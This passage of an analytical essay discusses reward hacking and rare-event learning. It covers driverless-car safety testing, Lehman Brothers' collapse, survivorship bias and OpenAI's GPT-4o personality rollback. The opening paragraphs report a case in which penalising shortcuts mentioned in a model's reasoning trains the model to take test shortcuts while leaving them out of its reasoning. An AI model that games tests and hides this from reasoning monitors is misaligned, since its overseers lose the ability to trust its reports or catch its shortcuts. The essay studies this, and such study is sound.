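With the penalty, a shortcut that the model mentions in its reasoning scores lower than honest work, as the penalty's designers would want, but an unmentioned shortcut still scores higher than either. The model doesn't need to plan to deceive for this to happen, because training strengthens whatever combination of reasoning and answer scores highest, and here that combination leaves the shortcut out of the reasoning.

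Google could see the change because it examined the solutions as well as what the model wrote about them. It also had an approximate control, a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. The evidence about the cause is therefore stronger than in OpenAI's case, although it comes from a single small run.

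Dragan and Popa cited the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy keeps the reasoning useful as evidence, but it doesn't remove the incentive to take shortcuts. Without the penalty, both kinds of shortcut in the table earn 1 and honest work still earns 0.6. To change that, the designers need tests that shortcuts fail, which requires a better measure of the true reward.

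### Rare events on the road

Reward is less of a problem for driverless cars, since people agree that crashes are bad, and crashes are easy to record. The rarity of crashes is a bigger problem. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, note that a driverless car as safe as a human driver would average about 100 million miles per fatal accident. They argue that this rarity affects how well a car can learn even when it has plenty of data.

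Training computes a small change to the neural network from each moment of driving, then applies the average of many such changes. Most moments are uneventful. Liu and Feng assume that the changes from these moments cancel out over time, but until then they add noise to the average.

Suppose one moment in 1,000 is critical and suggestions have a typical size of 1. Suggestions from critical moments average 0.5 in the right direction, and the others average 0. Over a million moments, the true average is 0.0005, but its standard error is 0.001, twice as large. If the designers set the suggestion from every uneventful moment to zero, the true average stays the same and the standard error falls to about 0.00003, a sixteenth of the average.

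The gain depends on knowing which moments are critical. Liu and Feng point out that training on crashes alone would not work, because the network also has to learn from near misses, in which the car's actions prevented a crash. Even a drive that ends in a crash may be uneventful until another driver makes a dangerous move.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a network to control simulated traffic and make a driverless car crash, with a reward of 20 for each crash and 0 otherwise. The network made no progress when it learned from all the data, but it found ways to cause crashes when it learned only from critical moments, which meant discarding 99.3% of the steps.

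They then trained traffic to behave normally most of the time and dangerously at selected moments, and used importance sampling to correct the resulting crash rate. The table shows how many simulated tests they needed to estimate the rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Tests with normal traffic | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 metres of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
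| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |

The reported speed-ups ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times across all the experiments. The tests also included a real car on physical tracks, where it reacted to virtual vehicles around it.

On the highway, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times more frequent, from one in 6.3 million tests to one in 310. The speed-up is only a tenth of that, from 190 million tests to 91,000, because some crashes in trained traffic carry far more weight in the estimate than others. The 91,000 tests contain about 290 of these unequally weighted crashes, while the 190 million tests with normal traffic contain about 30 crashes that all count the same.

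This corrects the developers' estimate of how often the car crashes. Only the networks controlling the surrounding traffic learned, and Feng and colleagues left training the car itself on near misses for later work.

Like any use of importance sampling, Feng and colleagues' method is only as accurate as the probabilities it starts from, which they took from recordings of human driving. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, says the method keeps moments such as another driver running a red light. If the recordings contain too few such drivers, the corrected crash rate will be too low.

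A poor measure of danger would also limit what the network learns. The researchers kept a moment if a crash seemed possible within a short time, such as one second, and designed this measure to keep too many moments rather than too few. But if it rated some dangerous situation as harmless, training would discard every example of that situation, and the network would learn as little about it as an agent whose w gives it no weight.

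### What happened at Lehman Brothers

Lee and colleagues' main real case for their hypothesis is the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. They write that it went bankrupt within 72 hours "without any precursor", and that only investors' perception of the company changed in that time. In a footnote they add that the US government put the bank's capacity to endure losses at 11.7%, and that this figure did not change during that period.

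There were many earlier signs of trouble. In June, Lehman had reported a quarterly loss of $2.8 billion, its first since going public in 1994. On 10 September it announced that it expected to lose another $3.9 billion. By 12 September its shares had fallen more than 90% since the start of the year.

Lehman's finances also changed in the last three days, along with perceptions of them. On 10 September 2008, Lehman said it held $41 billion in liquid assets. Two days later, it had less than $2 billion that it could readily turn into cash, according to a 2010 report by Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate the collapse.

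The 11.7% figure gives Lee and colleagues little support. It is presumably a capital ratio, which compares a bank's own capital with its risk-adjusted assets. Such a ratio measures how large a loss the bank could absorb if its assets are worth what it says they are. It does not measure whether the bank can repay loans due tomorrow, and Lehman depended on loans it had to renew every day.

When a bank has such loans, its lenders can be right to withdraw even if they misjudge nothing. Suppose ten lenders have each lent 10 to a bank whose assets are worth 100 but would fetch only 60 in a hurried sale. If they all stay, they all get their money back. A lender who expects the other nine to withdraw should try to withdraw first, because the last in the queue will get nothing. Their withdrawals also force the hurried sale, which cuts the value of the assets from 100 to 60, so the lenders' beliefs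 change the environment as well as describing it. A bank run is therefore a poor example of a disaster in an unchanging world.

Lee and colleagues' own theory makes the 72-hour window less impressive. They state in Proposition 1 that any black swan counts as arising in an unchanging environment over some interval of time. In one example, they shrink the interval to a single time step, during which nothing can change. Almost any disaster would count if the window were short enough. American house prices fell sharply over the two years before Lehman failed, and the bank held large investments in property.

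Investors misjudged Lehman partly because the company misled them. Valukas found that Lehman had used an accounting device called Repo 105 to temporarily take about $50 billion off its balance sheet just before it reported its results. Even an investor with accurate u and w would have been misled, because the reward channel was corrupt, in the terms of Everitt and colleagues.

The bank's failure was also not an S-black swan for the investors who had been buying insurance against it, since they did not treat it as impossible. They bought this insurance as credit default swaps, at prices that rose during 2008.

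Lehman's managers fit the hypothesis better. Valukas found that they had expanded into risky property investments as the market weakened and repeatedly exceeded the bank's own risk limits. They may have underestimated the danger, or understood it and given it too little weight. They may also have judged correctly that they would keep the profits while others bore much of the loss. The record doesn't show which explanation is right, and only the first two involve distorted perception or false belief.

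When lenders finally corrected their view of the bank, they refused to lend, and that refusal brought on the loss.

### Cases that leave no record

Lee and colleagues add the case of Victor Prather, who drowned on 4 May 1961 after a balloon flight to 113,720 feet to test a pressure suit. He had opened his faceplate to breathe fresh air, and the suit filled with water when he slipped during the rescue. They conclude that people underestimated the risk of opening the faceplate. A fatal accident doesn't prove this, though it may be true. To show that, one would have to know how often people had opened their faceplates in similar conditions without harm.

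The same problem affects any list of disasters. Suppose 90 of 100 banks dismiss a certain risk, and each bank has a 10% chance of being ruined by it, whatever its managers believe. On average, ten banks fail. Nine of those ten had dismissed the risk, as had 81 of the 90 survivors, so the share is 90% in both groups. Someone who studied only the failures would miss this and might well call misperception the cause.

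Records of corrections are incomplete in a different way. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, and it published this kind of detailed account for the one that failed publicly. If OpenAI had fixed an earlier version before release because testers had doubts, outsiders would probably never have heard about it. Outsiders also don't know how often testers disliked a version that turned out to be fine.

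These missing numbers matter because OpenAI chose to block launches over such doubts, even when other tests look good. If testers object to ten versions and only one is faulty, the new rule delays nine good versions to stop one bad one. That could still be worthwhile, depending on how much harm the bad one would do, but a single failure isn't enough to estimate the ratio.
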